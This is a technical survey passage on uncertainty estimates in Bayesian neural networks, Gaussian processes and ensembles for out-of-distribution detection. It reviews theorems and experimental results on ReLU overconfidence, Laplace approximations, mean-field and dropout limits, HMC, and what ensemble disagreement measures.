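$$g(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac2m}\sum_{j=1}^m\cos(\omega_j\cdot x+b_j),\qquad \omega_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\,l^{-2}I),\quad b_j\sim\mathcal U(0,2\pi).$$

This is the cosine network with uniform phases, so its covariance is exactly the RBF kernel. Its values at the clusters give little information about its values in the gaps, and the ensemble stayed uncertain there.

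They then sorted each of eight standard regression datasets by one input, held out the middle third as OOD, and measured how well the ensemble's spread separated held-out points from ordinary test points. They also computed the correlation between the spread and the size of the prediction error. In the table, the figures for the eight datasets are averages, and the other figures come from the three-cluster problem.

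| Ensemble | OOD AUROC, eight datasets | Error–uncertainty correlation, eight datasets | OOD AUROC, three clusters | Error–uncertainty correlation, three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.931 | 0.410 |
| ReLU prior | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.995 | 0.393 |
| RFN prior, $l=0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.997 | 0.681 |
| RFN prior, $l=0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.997 | 0.596 |

The RFN prior with the shortest length scale was the best detector, but on the eight datasets its uncertainty correlated less well with errors than the bootstrapped ensemble's did. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore caution that a model that recognises unfamiliar regions does not necessarily rank prediction errors accurately. The correlations are approximate because the reference was a network trained on the full dataset rather than a known true function.

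The AUROC figures count only OOD points whose prediction error is above the 90th percentile of in-distribution errors, so they exclude unfamiliar inputs that the model happened to predict well. AUROC also measures only how points rank, so it can be high when the variance in a gap is small, as long as the variance at the clusters is even smaller. On the three-cluster problem, the ReLU prior that had visibly lost its uncertainty still scored 0.995, but a detector with a fixed threshold could miss the whole gap.

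A builder could also use the random cosines as fixed features in Bayesian linear regression, which gives an exact posterior with much less computation than a full GP. Diaz-Bone and colleagues note that with a finite number of features, the model suffers from "variance starvation", meaning it underestimates its uncertainty away from the data. With 1,000 features, for example, 1,000 independent noise-free labels determine every weight, so the variance is zero everywhere.

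### Good extrapolation removes the warning

For exact GP regression the conflict with generalisation follows from an identity. If the true function is a draw from the prior, the expected squared error of the prediction is the posterior variance:

$$\mathbb E\big[(f(x^*)-\bar f(x^*))^2\big]=v(x^*).$$

Under an RBF prior, the variance far from the data returns to 1 and the prediction returns to the prior mean of zero. A model that could make useful predictions for distant inputs would have a lower variance there.

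D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with a sine wave. They drew 35 training inputs between 0 and 12.5, almost two full periods, and compared an RBF kernel with a periodic kernel. On withheld data, the periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014 (varying by 0.008 between runs), and the RBF kernel had 0.029 (varying by 0.016). But the periodic kernel's uncertainty did not grow away from the data. If the kernel has period $P$, then $v(x+P)=v(x)$, so once the data cover every phase, the variance is low along the entire line.

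Standard model selection favours the periodic kernel, which is the worse detector. The average log marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the labels are under each prior, was −23.5 for the periodic kernel and −27.6 for the RBF kernel, or odds of nearly 60 to 1. D'Angelo and Henning find the same tendency in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit a model's expected error on new data. These bounds improve when the posterior fits the data while staying close to the prior. A prior restricted to periodic functions makes that easier, but it excludes the varied functions that would disagree away from the data.

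Whether the periodic model fails as a detector depends on what it is meant to flag. If the signal really is periodic, the model's prediction at $x=1000$ is good, and an operator who wants warnings only about unreliable predictions doesn't need one there. The model also gives no warning to an operator who wants to know when a sensor has left its normal range. If the signal stops repeating after $x=12.5$, the model's predictions will be wrong while its uncertainty stays low, and nothing in the training data will reveal the error.

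### Uncertainty that survives can spoil the prediction

A prior that still influences predictions away from the data can also make them worse. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) used HMC to sample the posterior and studied covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right label for each input does not. They tested a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image network, on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images. The BNN had 44% accuracy, compared with 69% for a single conventionally trained network. On ordinary test images, the BNN was more accurate by over five percentage points.

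MNIST contains a simple example of the cause. Some pixels near the border are zero in every training image, so the first-layer weights attached to them always multiply zero and cannot affect the likelihood. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the rest, their posterior equals their prior. Conventional training with weight decay drives these weights to zero. Suppose that noise sets 100 of these pixels to 0.5. The conventional network's output does not change, because its weights on these pixels are zero. In the BNN, the input to each hidden unit gains a random amount with variance $100\times0.5^2\,\sigma_0^2=25\,\sigma_0^2$, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the prior variance of a weight.

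Izmailov and colleagues prove a more general version for Gaussian priors. If some linear combination of the inputs is constant over the training set, $\sum_j c_jx_j=c_0$, then the matching combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior distribution in the posterior. Consistent with this, the weights sampled in an MNIST experiment had almost exactly their prior distribution along directions in which the images hardly varied. Noise in those directions worsened the performance of the BNN but not of the conventional network, while noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both networks similarly.

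The damage to the average prediction depends on the nonlinearity. In a model that is linear in its weights, the random contributions are as often positive as negative, so they cancel in the average. A ReLU unit sets negative inputs to 0, so they no longer cancel the positive ones. For example, if a unit normally receives an input of 0, adding Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1 raises its average output from 0 to 0.40. GP regression is linear in this sense, and Izmailov and colleagues say that averaging typically does not harm its predictions, because it gives the same prediction as the single most probable function. That prediction can still be poor, since an RBF model returns to its prior mean.

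Weights that keep their prior help a detector because noise in the border pixels makes sampled networks give different predictions, no matter how many clean digits they were trained on. They don't help with inputs that leave those pixels at zero, such as a letter drawn in the middle of the frame.

Izmailov and colleagues propose the EmpCov prior, which gives the first-layer weights the covariance $\alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs and $\epsilon$ is small. Directions in which the training inputs never vary then have a prior variance of only $\epsilon$. This prior considerably improved accuracy on shifted images, although the BNN still did worse than conventional training on some corruptions. But it also reduces the disagreement that would have flagged the noise in the example with 100 noisy pixels, because the random contribution falls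 from $25\,\sigma_0^2$ to $25\,\epsilon$.

### Use a separate detector

Prediction and scoring can use separate models, one with whichever prior predicts best and the other with a distance-based prior. This is simple for GP regression with a fixed kernel, because the posterior variance does not depend on the labels. Diaz-Bone and colleagues did something similar in their regression tests. They trained each scoring network without labels, only to cancel its random function at the training inputs, and used a separate network for the predictions.

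With the sine wave, the periodic model could then keep its lower error while an RBF detector flagged every input well beyond 12.5. In the MNIST example, a conventional network could ignore the noisy border pixels while the detector flagged them. If the aim is to recognise inputs far from the training data, using a separate detector removes the conflict between prediction and detection.

Separating the detector from the predictor creates a new problem if the aim is to recognise untrustworthy predictions, because the detector's variance describes the errors its own model would make, not the predictor's. The detector would flag $x=1000$ even if the periodic prediction there is excellent, and it could accept an input near the data even if the predictor is wrong there. The operator also has to decide what to do with a flagged input whose prediction may be fine.

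The main advantage of GP variance over a nearest-neighbour rule is that it comes from the same model as the predictions. A separate detector loses this advantage, and the nearest-neighbour rule has the stronger guarantee. Both still need a suitable distance. For images, that may require a distance-aware feature extractor, which is a network trained so that distances between its features remain informative.

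## Check what is guaranteed for classifiers far from the data

The exact variance formula for GP regression does not cover class labels, so a builder has to approximate a classifier's posterior.

A classifier's probabilities also saturate. A two-class network outputs one number, the logit $z$, and the sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns it into the probability of class 1. A logit of 2 gives 0.88, a logit of 4 gives 0.98 and a logit of 8 gives 0.9997. Two sampled networks with logits of 10 and 1,000 therefore give almost the same probability. High variance between sampled networks does not guarantee an uncertain prediction, because the spread of the logits has to be large compared with their mean.

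The results below mostly concern confidence, the highest class probability in the averaged prediction. With two classes, predictive entropy falls as confidence rises, so both give the same ranking of inputs by uncertainty.

### One ReLU network becomes certain along almost every ray

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, for almost every input $x$, the confidence of a ReLU classifier on $\alpha x$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

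The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise affine. Each hidden unit is either on, passing its input through unchanged, or off, outputting zero. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the network is an affine function, $Vx+a$. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so they divide the input space into finitely many regions, and each region is convex. A straight line cannot leave a convex region and come back. A ray from the origin therefore crosses finitely many regions and then stays in the last one.

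In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k$, where $v_k$ is the $k$-th row of $V$. The gap between the logit with the largest slope and each of the others grows linearly with $\alpha$, so the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. For example, if three classes have slopes of 1, 0.5 and −1 and no offsets, the highest probability is 0.57 at $\alpha=1$, 0.993 at $\alpha=10$ and 0.99995 at $\alpha=20$.

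The theorem assumes that no two rows of $V$ are identical in any region, so slopes tie only on a negligible set of inputs. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak. Their result covers convolutional and residual layers, leaky ReLU, and average and max pooling. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$, does not prevent high confidence far from the data. With $T=10$, the three-class example still reaches 0.99995, but at $\alpha=200$ instead of $\alpha=20$.

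Hein and colleagues also scaled images of uniform noise by increasing $\alpha$ until the network was 99.9% confident. The median $\alpha$ was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN. Training the MNIST network to be uncertain on noise images raised its $\alpha$ to $3\times10^{15}$, but the same training left $\alpha$ at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

The same paper proves the opposite for an RBF network with one bump $e^{-\gamma r^2}$ on each training input. Let $A$ be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. If the nearest training input is at a distance $r$ with

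$$r^2\ge\frac1\gamma\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)},$$

then each of the $K$ class probabilities is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$. With ten classes, $A=100$ and bumps of width 1 ($\gamma=\tfrac12$), all ten probabilities lie between 0.09 and 0.11 at any input more than 3.8 widths from every training input. This network has one fixed setting of its weights, so its uncertainty far away comes from the bumps and not from Bayesian averaging.

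### Put a Gaussian on the last layer

Kristiadi and colleagues studied how much a Gaussian distribution over the weights reduces a two-class ReLU network's overconfidence far from the data. In the simplest version, all layers but the last are fixed, and together they compute a feature vector $\phi(x)$. The last layer's weights $w$ have a Gaussian distribution with mean $m$ and covariance $S$, and the logit is $w\cdot\phi(x)$.

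The Laplace approximation supplies $m$ and $S$. It places a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior and matches the curvature there. The mean $m$ is therefore the weight setting that ordinary training with weight decay finds, and the covariance is

$$S=\Big(H+\frac1{\sigma_0^2}I\Big)^{-1},\qquad H=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the trained network's probability of class 1 at training input $x_i$. The labels affect $S$ through $p_i$, whereas the variance in GP regression ignores them. A training point with $p_i=0.5$ contributes a factor of 0.25, and one with $p_i=0.99$ contributes 0.0099. Points that the network classifies confidently therefore reduce the variance very little.

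Under this Gaussian, the logit at $x$ has mean $m\cdot\phi$ and variance $\phi^\top S\phi$. The predicted probability is the average of the sigmoid over that distribution, which has no closed form. The probit approximation replaces the sigmoid with a rescaled $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, because the average of $\Phi$ does have a closed form. Converting the result back gives a probability of $\sigma(z)$ with

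$$z(x)=\frac{m\cdot\phi(x)}{\sqrt{1+\tfrac\pi8\,\phi(x)^\top S\,\phi(x)}}.$$

A mean logit of 4 gives a probability of 0.98 if the variance is zero and 0.81 if the variance is 16. $z$ always has the same sign as the mean logit, so the averaging never changes the predicted class.

Along a ray, the features eventually grow in proportion to $\alpha$ in some direction $u$. The numerator and the square root then both grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and their ratio settles at a constant:

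$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}|z(\alpha x)|=\frac{|m\cdot u|}{\sqrt{\tfrac\pi8\,u^\top S\,u}}\le\frac{\lVert m\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac\pi8\,\lambda_{\min}(S)}}.$$

The inequality holds because $|m\cdot u|$ is at most $\lVert m\rVert\lVert u\rVert$ and $u^\top S u$ is at least $\lambda_{\min}(S)\lVert u\rVert^2$, where $\lambda_{\min}(S)$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $S$. The confidence far from the data is therefore at most the sigmoid of the right-hand side, which is below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the layers.

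### The bound in numbers

For $\lVert m\rVert=2$, the bound depends on the smallest eigenvalue as follows:

| Smallest eigenvalue of $S$ | Upper bound on confidence |
|---|---|
| 62 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.99996 |
| 0.01 | 1 minus about $10^{-14}$ |

The formula for $S$ gives a smallest eigenvalue of $1/(1/\sigma_0^2+\lambda_{\max}(H))$, which can never exceed the prior variance. A bound of 0.6 would need a prior variance of at least 62 and almost no data. $H$ is a sum over training points, so its largest eigenvalue usually grows with the dataset. If each point adds 0.01 to that eigenvalue and the prior variance is 1, the smallest eigenvalue of $S$ is 0.5 with 100 points and about 0.01 with 10,000, which is too small for the bound to be useful.

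A more basic problem is that the bound does not depend on distance from the data. The two inequalities behind it hold for any feature vector, and the 1 under the square root only lowers the confidence further. The last-layer bound therefore applies to every input, including the training inputs. If a covariance guaranteed a confidence of at most 0.6 far from the data, it would also impose that limit on every familiar image.

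In a network without biases, the confidence rises towards its limit as $\alpha$ grows, so a brightened copy of a digit gets a higher confidence than the digit itself.

The limit along a particular ray can be much lower than the bound, because it depends on the variance in the direction $u$ rather than the smallest variance in any direction. For example, with two features, $m=(2,0)$, and variances of 0.01 and 1 in $S$, the bound is effectively 1. But if the features grow in the direction $(1,3)$, the limit is only 0.74, because the second feature adds a lot of variance. A builder can compute this limit for the rays that matter instead of relying on the bound.

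This helps to explain why the experiments went better than the bound suggests. Kristiadi and colleagues used the two classes that were hardest to tell apart in each of four image datasets, and tested on uniform noise multiplied by 100. The ordinary networks had a mean confidence of at least 98.8% on this noise. With the last-layer Laplace approximation, the mean was between 50.6% and 67.5%, and the AUROC was between 0.936 and 0.998. Confidence on ordinary test images also fell, from 99.9% to 79.4% for the MNIST pair. They chose the prior variance partly by how uncertain it made the network on noise images, so the method was tuned on inputs similar to the test noise.

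The theorem covers only two-class classifiers. With all ten MNIST classes and noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer approximation was still 99.9% confident. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the eigenvalues of the covariance were too small.

### Make the variance grow faster than the squared logit

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) point out in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* that the remaining confidence comes from how fast the logit's mean and variance grow. Far from the data, the mean grows like $\alpha$ and the variance like $\alpha^2$, so the standard deviation grows at the same rate as the mean and the confidence approaches a constant. If the variance grew like $\alpha^3$, $z$ would shrink like $1/\sqrt\alpha$ and the probability would approach one half.

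The table gives the confidence at a mean logit of $2\alpha$ for a single network, for a BNN with logit variance $\alpha^2$, and for the same BNN with an extra variance of $0.01\alpha^3$.

| $\alpha$ | Single network | Variance $\alpha^2$ | Variance $\alpha^2+0.01\alpha^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
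| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

To obtain cubic growth, they add infinitely many ReLU units with independent random weights. The units' kinks, the points where they switch on, are spread evenly along each input axis, and the units point away from the origin. At position $x>0$ on one axis, a unit with its kink at $c<x$ outputs $x-c$, so the total variance is proportional to

$$\int_0^x(x-c)^2\,dc=\frac{x^3}3.$$

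With finitely many units, no more units switch on beyond the last kink, so the variance grows only quadratically there. The usual ReLU kernel describes an infinitely wide network, but its variance also grows only quadratically because its prior concentrates the kinks near the origin.

The extra random function has almost no variance near the origin. If the builder centres and scales the inputs so that the data lie there, the labels hardly affect the extra function and its posterior is approximately its prior, so the method can extend a network that has already been trained. Each time the builder samples a network, they add Gaussian noise to each logit, with a variance proportional to the average of $|x_i|^3$ over the input coordinates. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence then tends to $1/C$ for $C$ classes as the input moves away from the data. They treat the network as linear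 in its weights and use a multi-class version of the probit approximation.

The guarantee is real, but the added term measures distance from the origin, not from the training points. At the empty centre of the two rings in the earlier regression example, the added variance would be zero. Because the term has little effect at ordinary distances, Kristiadi and colleagues also apply the same construction to the features in each hidden layer, where an image may be far from the data even if it is near in pixel space.

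In one experiment they added the extension to three other BNN approximations and tested them on uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. For CIFAR-10, the extension lowered the mean confidence from 46–65% to 22–30%. The theoretical limit for ten classes is 10%. Part of the gap probably comes from averaging only ten draws. When the added noise is huge, each draw puts nearly all its probability on a random class. The class picked most often then gets 27.5% of the ten draws on average, which is also the confidence that two of the three methods reached on SVHN.

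Kristiadi and colleagues found that the benefit on unscaled images depended on the dataset. For a network trained on MNIST and tested on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, tuning the extension on validation data raised the AUROC from 0.968 to 0.997. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROC went from 0.963 to 0.962. Tuning on noise images as well lowered the CIFAR-10 AUROC to 0.958 and increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8 to 12.5 percentage points.

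### Far away, sampled networks vote

For a builder who uses a fixed set of sampled networks, one result seems to contradict the optimistic ones. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) consider any finite set of ReLU classifiers, such as a deep ensemble or 100 draws from a BNN. They prove that as one input coordinate grows without limit, the maximum probability, the variance of the class probabilities, the predictive entropy and the mutual information all converge to fixed values. The proof assumes that $V$ has no zero entries in the region where each network ends up, so that every logit responds to every coordinate.

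Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably identify OOD inputs. The theorem alone does not prove this, because the fixed value the scores converge to could be high. The variance of a GP with an RBF kernel also converges to a fixed value far from the data, and it detects OOD inputs well because that value is the prior variance.

Along almost every ray, each network's probability for one class approaches 1, so averaging the networks' predictions amounts to counting votes, and the vote determines the score's limit. With five networks and two classes, the predictive entropy approaches 0 if the vote is unanimous, 0.50 if it is four to one, and 0.67 if it is three to two. The mutual information approaches the same values because each network's entropy goes to zero.

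This also reconciles the theorems. One network always wins its own vote, so its confidence tends to 1. If the last-layer weights have a Gaussian distribution, the share of networks that vote for class 1 tends to

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m\cdot u}{\sqrt{u^\top S\,u}}\right),$$

which is strictly between 0 and 1. With $\lVert m\rVert=2$ and a smallest eigenvalue of 1, this share can reach 0.977. That is slightly above the bound of 0.96, which applies to the probit approximation and not to the exact average. The infinite-feature extension avoids the problem because a function with infinitely many kinks has no last linear region. Its predictive entropy still converges to a fixed value, but that value is the maximum, $\ln C$.

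The detector can also miss disagreement if it samples too few networks. If each sampled network has an 80% chance of classifying the input as class 1, five independent draws all agree 33% of the time. With 100 draws, unanimous agreement is practically impossible.

Ulmer and Cinà plotted these scores for two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. A single network, a dropout network and an ordinary ensemble all had large open-ended regions of nearly constant uncertainty. The effect was weaker for an ensemble trained to make its members differ. In the plots of mutual information, uncertainty was lowest around the training data, as a detector requires. Ulmer and Cinà list adding Bayesian capabilities to a network as one possible remedy, citing the work on last-layer Gaussians.

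All four scores in the theorem use probabilities, and the softmax removes the information about distance that the logits contain. In the last region, each network's logits change linearly with $\alpha$, so their variance across networks grows like $\alpha^2$ unless the networks have the same slopes. A builder can threshold this variance instead. It is still a poor measure of distance near the data, and in networks without biases, it is lower for a faint copy of a training image than for the image itself.

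### Pixels cannot go to infinity

All the limits in this section describe inputs that grow without bound. This can be realistic for sensor readings or medical records. For example, a pressure recorded in pascals instead of bars is 100,000 times too large. This is close to the case Ulmer and Cinà analyse, where one coordinate grows and the others stay fixed.

Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so, as Hein and colleagues state, their theorem does not directly apply to images. An MNIST digit with pure white strokes cannot be scaled up without leaving this range. It can only be scaled down, which makes it dimmer, and the limits imply nothing about dimmer copies.

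Overconfidence does occur inside the pixel range, but the evidence is experimental. After scaling their noise images, Hein and colleagues reduced every pixel value above 1 to 1. The ordinarily trained networks still gave at least 98.7% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%. These images are strange, however. At the median scaling factor for SVHN, about 96% of the pixels would be at their maximum value, leaving a nearly white image with a few darker specks.

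Kristiadi and colleagues ran experiments on both distant noise and ordinary OOD images, so the results can be compared directly. The table gives the AUROC of a single network and of its last-layer Laplace approximation, with confidence as the score.

| Training images | Noise × 2,000: single | Noise × 2,000: Laplace | Ordinary OOD images | Single | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.096 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.974 | 0.982 |
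| CIFAR-10 | 0.109 | 1.000 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| SVHN | 0.119 | 0.996 | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.028 | 0.999 | SVHN | 0.788 | 0.804 |

On distant noise, the single networks rank almost everything the wrong way round, as expected from the theorem by Hein and colleagues, and the Laplace approximation fixes this in three of the four cases. The single networks already do fairly well on ordinary OOD images, where the approximation adds less than 0.02. The clearest example is MNIST, where the same Laplace approximation scores 0.982 on clothing and 0.096 on distant noise. A builder working with images therefore cannot use the presence or absence of a guarantee at infinity to infer performance at ordinary distances.

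## Check what the approximation does to the uncertainty

A proof about the exact posterior applies to a detector that uses an approximation only if the approximation keeps the relevant property. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways the approximation can fail to do so. Most methods choose a family of simple distributions over the weights and then select one member. The family may contain no distribution with the right uncertainty, or the method may select the wrong member.

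### One hidden layer: no uncertainty in the gap

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent Gaussian distribution. Monte Carlo dropout treats each random pattern of switched-off units as a sampled network. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) objects that the resulting distribution puts all its probability on a finite set of weight settings, and that its spread depends on a dropout rate the user picks arbitrarily.

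Foong and colleagues prove that both families are too restrictive for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For the mean-field family, take two inputs $p$ and $q$ on opposite sides of the origin, so that the segment between them passes through it. At any point $r$ on the segment that is closer to the origin than both,

$$\operatorname{Var}[f(r)]\le\operatorname{Var}[f(p)]+\operatorname{Var}[f(q)].$$

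The same bound holds on segments that cross a plane $x_d=0$ at a right angle, for points closer to the plane than either end. When dropout isn't applied to the inputs, the variance is a convex function of the input, so its value anywhere on a segment is at most the larger of its values at the two ends.

The dropout proof is short. The first-layer weights are fixed and the output weights $w_j$ are independent, so

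$$\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]=\operatorname{Var}[b]+\sum_j\operatorname{Var}[w_j]\,h(u_j(x))^2.$$

Each $u_j$ is affine in $x$, the square of a ReLU is convex, and a sum of convex functions with positive coefficients is convex. In the exact posterior, the output weights are correlated, which adds terms that can be negative, so the variance can be low at two clusters and high between them. Mean-field inference also randomises the first layer, which adds a non-convex term, so the bound for mean-field inference is weaker and covers fewer segments.

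The simplified two-cluster problem from the section on architectures shows the size of the effect. With training points at $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$, the exact variance of a wide one-layer ReLU network was 0.02 at each point and 0.36 at the origin. If an approximation gives the correct variance at the two training points, its variance at the origin can be at most 0.04 for mean-field and 0.02 for dropout. A detector with a threshold of 0.1 would flag the origin under the exact posterior and accept it under either approximation. These bounds hold for every member of each approximating family, so a better optimiser or a different prior cannot raise the variance at the origin above them.

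Exact Bayesian linear regression also has a convex variance, so Foong and colleagues checked that the model was not the cause of the low uncertainty between clusters of data. On a regression problem with two clusters, HMC and the infinite-width GP gave almost the same results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout gave as little uncertainty between the clusters as at them.

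The theorems don't rule out the variance growing outwards, so these detectors may still flag inputs beyond the outermost data. The mean-field theorem may not apply if both clusters lie on the same side of the origin, although the paper's plots for segments between random points look similar.

### More layers allow the gap, but training may not find it

With two hidden layers, the restriction disappears. Foong and colleagues prove that on any closed and bounded region, both families can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous, non-negative variance function $v(x)$ as closely as we like. Their mean-field construction ends in two hidden units. The earlier weights have almost no variance, so both units are practically deterministic. One unit produces the mean, and the other outputs $\sqrt{v(x)}$ and has an output weight with mean 0 and variance 1, so it contributes a variance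 of exactly $v(x)$. The result fails at any depth for dropout that also drops inputs, because the variance then cannot be small at both of two inputs whose mean predictions differ greatly.

Training did not produce such solutions. Foong and colleagues divided the GP's standard deviation by the approximation's at 300 points along a line through the two clusters. In the gap, the ratio was often around 10 for both methods, which means the approximation's variance was about 100 times too small. At the clusters, the ratio was somewhat below 1. Adding layers did not help. When they started mean-field training from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty in the gap, training removed it, so the training objective is at least partly the cause of the underestimate.

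*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives more reason to think depth helps. Its mean-field network with three layers of 100 units had substantial uncertainty in the gap, though less than HMC. But the experiment included a search over temperatures from 0.1 to 100 to balance the prior against the data, whereas Foong and colleagues did not adjust the temperature. At any temperature other than 1, the network does not approximate the posterior under the stated prior, so the guarantees for that prior would not apply even if the result in the gap were useful.

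Foong and colleagues also used a dataset with 14 input variables, on the condition of naval propulsion plants. They trained each model on five labelled points, then 50 times added the label of the remaining point with the highest variance, which is also the point a detector would rank as most unfamiliar. The table gives the root-mean-square error on test data afterwards, alongside the error when the points were chosen at random. A model that always predicts 0 would have an error of about 1.

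| Method | One hidden layer: highest variance | One hidden layer: random | Four hidden layers: highest variance | Four hidden layers: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite-width GP | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, using the approximate variance to choose points was far worse than choosing them at random. The mean-field model selected no points from many clusters, including all those nearest the origin, which lie roughly between the others. Dropout kept choosing points from clusters it had already sampled heavily, because its uncertainty there did not fall.

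### Monte Carlo sampling on an image network

HMC doesn't restrict the posterior to a fixed family of distributions, but it takes so much computation that builders use something else. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on a 20-layer image network with 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three chains, discarding 50 samples from each and keeping 240. Each sample took 70,248 passes through the training set, so the whole run needed as much computation as over 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

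They then used the confidence of the averaged prediction to detect images from two other datasets. For comparison, they also tested an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks and two specialised detectors: ODIN, which adjusts the network's confidence, and the Mahalanobis method, which measures distance between the network's internal features. The table gives the AUROC.

| OOD images | HMC | Deep ensemble | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
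|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.882 |
| SVHN | 0.881 | 0.853 | 0.967 | 0.991 |

HMC did slightly better than the ensemble, but on SVHN it was well behind both specialised detectors. It is the closest thing to an exact posterior on a real image task in the work discussed here, and it was a mediocre detector. However, confidence mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so the experiment did not test disagreement separately. The chains also had not fully converged. By a standard diagnostic, they agreed closely on about 91% of the predicted probabilities for test images, but some individual weights had clearly different distributions from chain to chain.

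Izmailov and colleagues offered HMC as a research tool, not as a practical method, and later work has used it that way. In the same year, Izmailov and Nicholson's covariate-shift study used HMC to explain why BNNs predict badly on corrupted images. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) used HMC as a reference for networks of up to about a million weights, but on a synthetic problem. For larger networks, the paper used mean-field inference instead.

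The 2021 run also compared HMC's predictions with those of methods that need less compute. Deep ensembles came closer to HMC than mean-field inference did, and about as close as a standard sampling method that uses small batches of data. This makes an ensemble a reasonable candidate for approximating a posterior, even though it wasn't designed for that purpose.

### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

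*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) argues that ensemble disagreement reflects the training procedure rather than the epistemic uncertainty. The argument starts with a problem that has one input, $X$, and a hidden fair coin flip, $J$, each equal to 0 or 1. When $X=1$, the label equals $J$. When $X=0$, the label is a fresh coin flip independent of $J$. All the training data have $X=0$.

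However many labels arrive, they carry no information about $J$, so the posterior still gives each value a probability of one half. At $X=1$, one of the two remaining functions predicts 0 and the other predicts 1, both with certainty. Their average entropy is zero and the entropy of their average is $\log 2$, so the mutual information is

$$I=\log 2-0\approx0.693\ \text{nats}$$

for any number of training examples. A single label at $X=1$ would remove it completely.

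Young uses the example to argue against the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data can remove, because whether the uncertainty is removed here depends on which data are added. The exact posterior works well for a detector in this example, since it keeps flagging $X=1$ indefinitely. The example also favours mutual information, which is zero at $X=0$, over predictive entropy, which is 0.693 nats at both inputs and so can't distinguish them.

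The effect does not require the regions to be perfectly separated. Suppose the label at $X=1$ equals $J$ only 90% of the time, which lowers the mutual information to 0.368 nats, and that one training input in 10,000 comes from $X=1$. Young's bound then implies that at least 0.092 nats remain on average after 7,800 examples, although unlimited data would eventually remove all of it.

The first result on ensembles is that their disagreement can fall to zero while the mutual information stays positive. It needs these assumptions:

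- The network can represent the exact Bayesian prediction, and that prediction alone minimises the average loss over tasks.
- Enough training brings every member close to it, whatever the random starting point.
- The disagreement score is bounded, changes continuously with the predictions, and is zero when they are identical.

In the coin problem, the best single prediction at $X=1$ is one half. Every ensemble member learns to predict this, so their disagreement disappears. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on the 90% version of the problem. Each network received 12 coin-flip labels and predicted the label at $X=1$, with new coins in every batch. The ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, while the true value remained 0.368.

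These networks were trained on labels at $X=1$ from many simulated tasks. The theorem therefore applies to networks trained to make Bayesian predictions from whole datasets, such as prior-fitted networks, but not to the usual deep ensemble, whose members train on one dataset with no labels from the region they are supposed to flag.

Young's other result is closer to that case, but only for linear models. Let there be more weights than training points and no label noise, and start each member from independent Gaussian weights with variance $\alpha^2$. Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that the training inputs span. The rest of the initial noise survives, and the variance across members is

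$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{ensemble}}[f(x)]=\alpha^2\lVert Px\rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ perpendicular to all the training inputs. The exact posterior variance under a weight prior of variance $\tau^2$ is $\tau^2\lVert Px\rVert^2$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\tau=1$, the ensemble reports 1% of the true variance. In experiments with 60 weights, 20 training points and 256 members, the formula had a median relative error of 1.9%.

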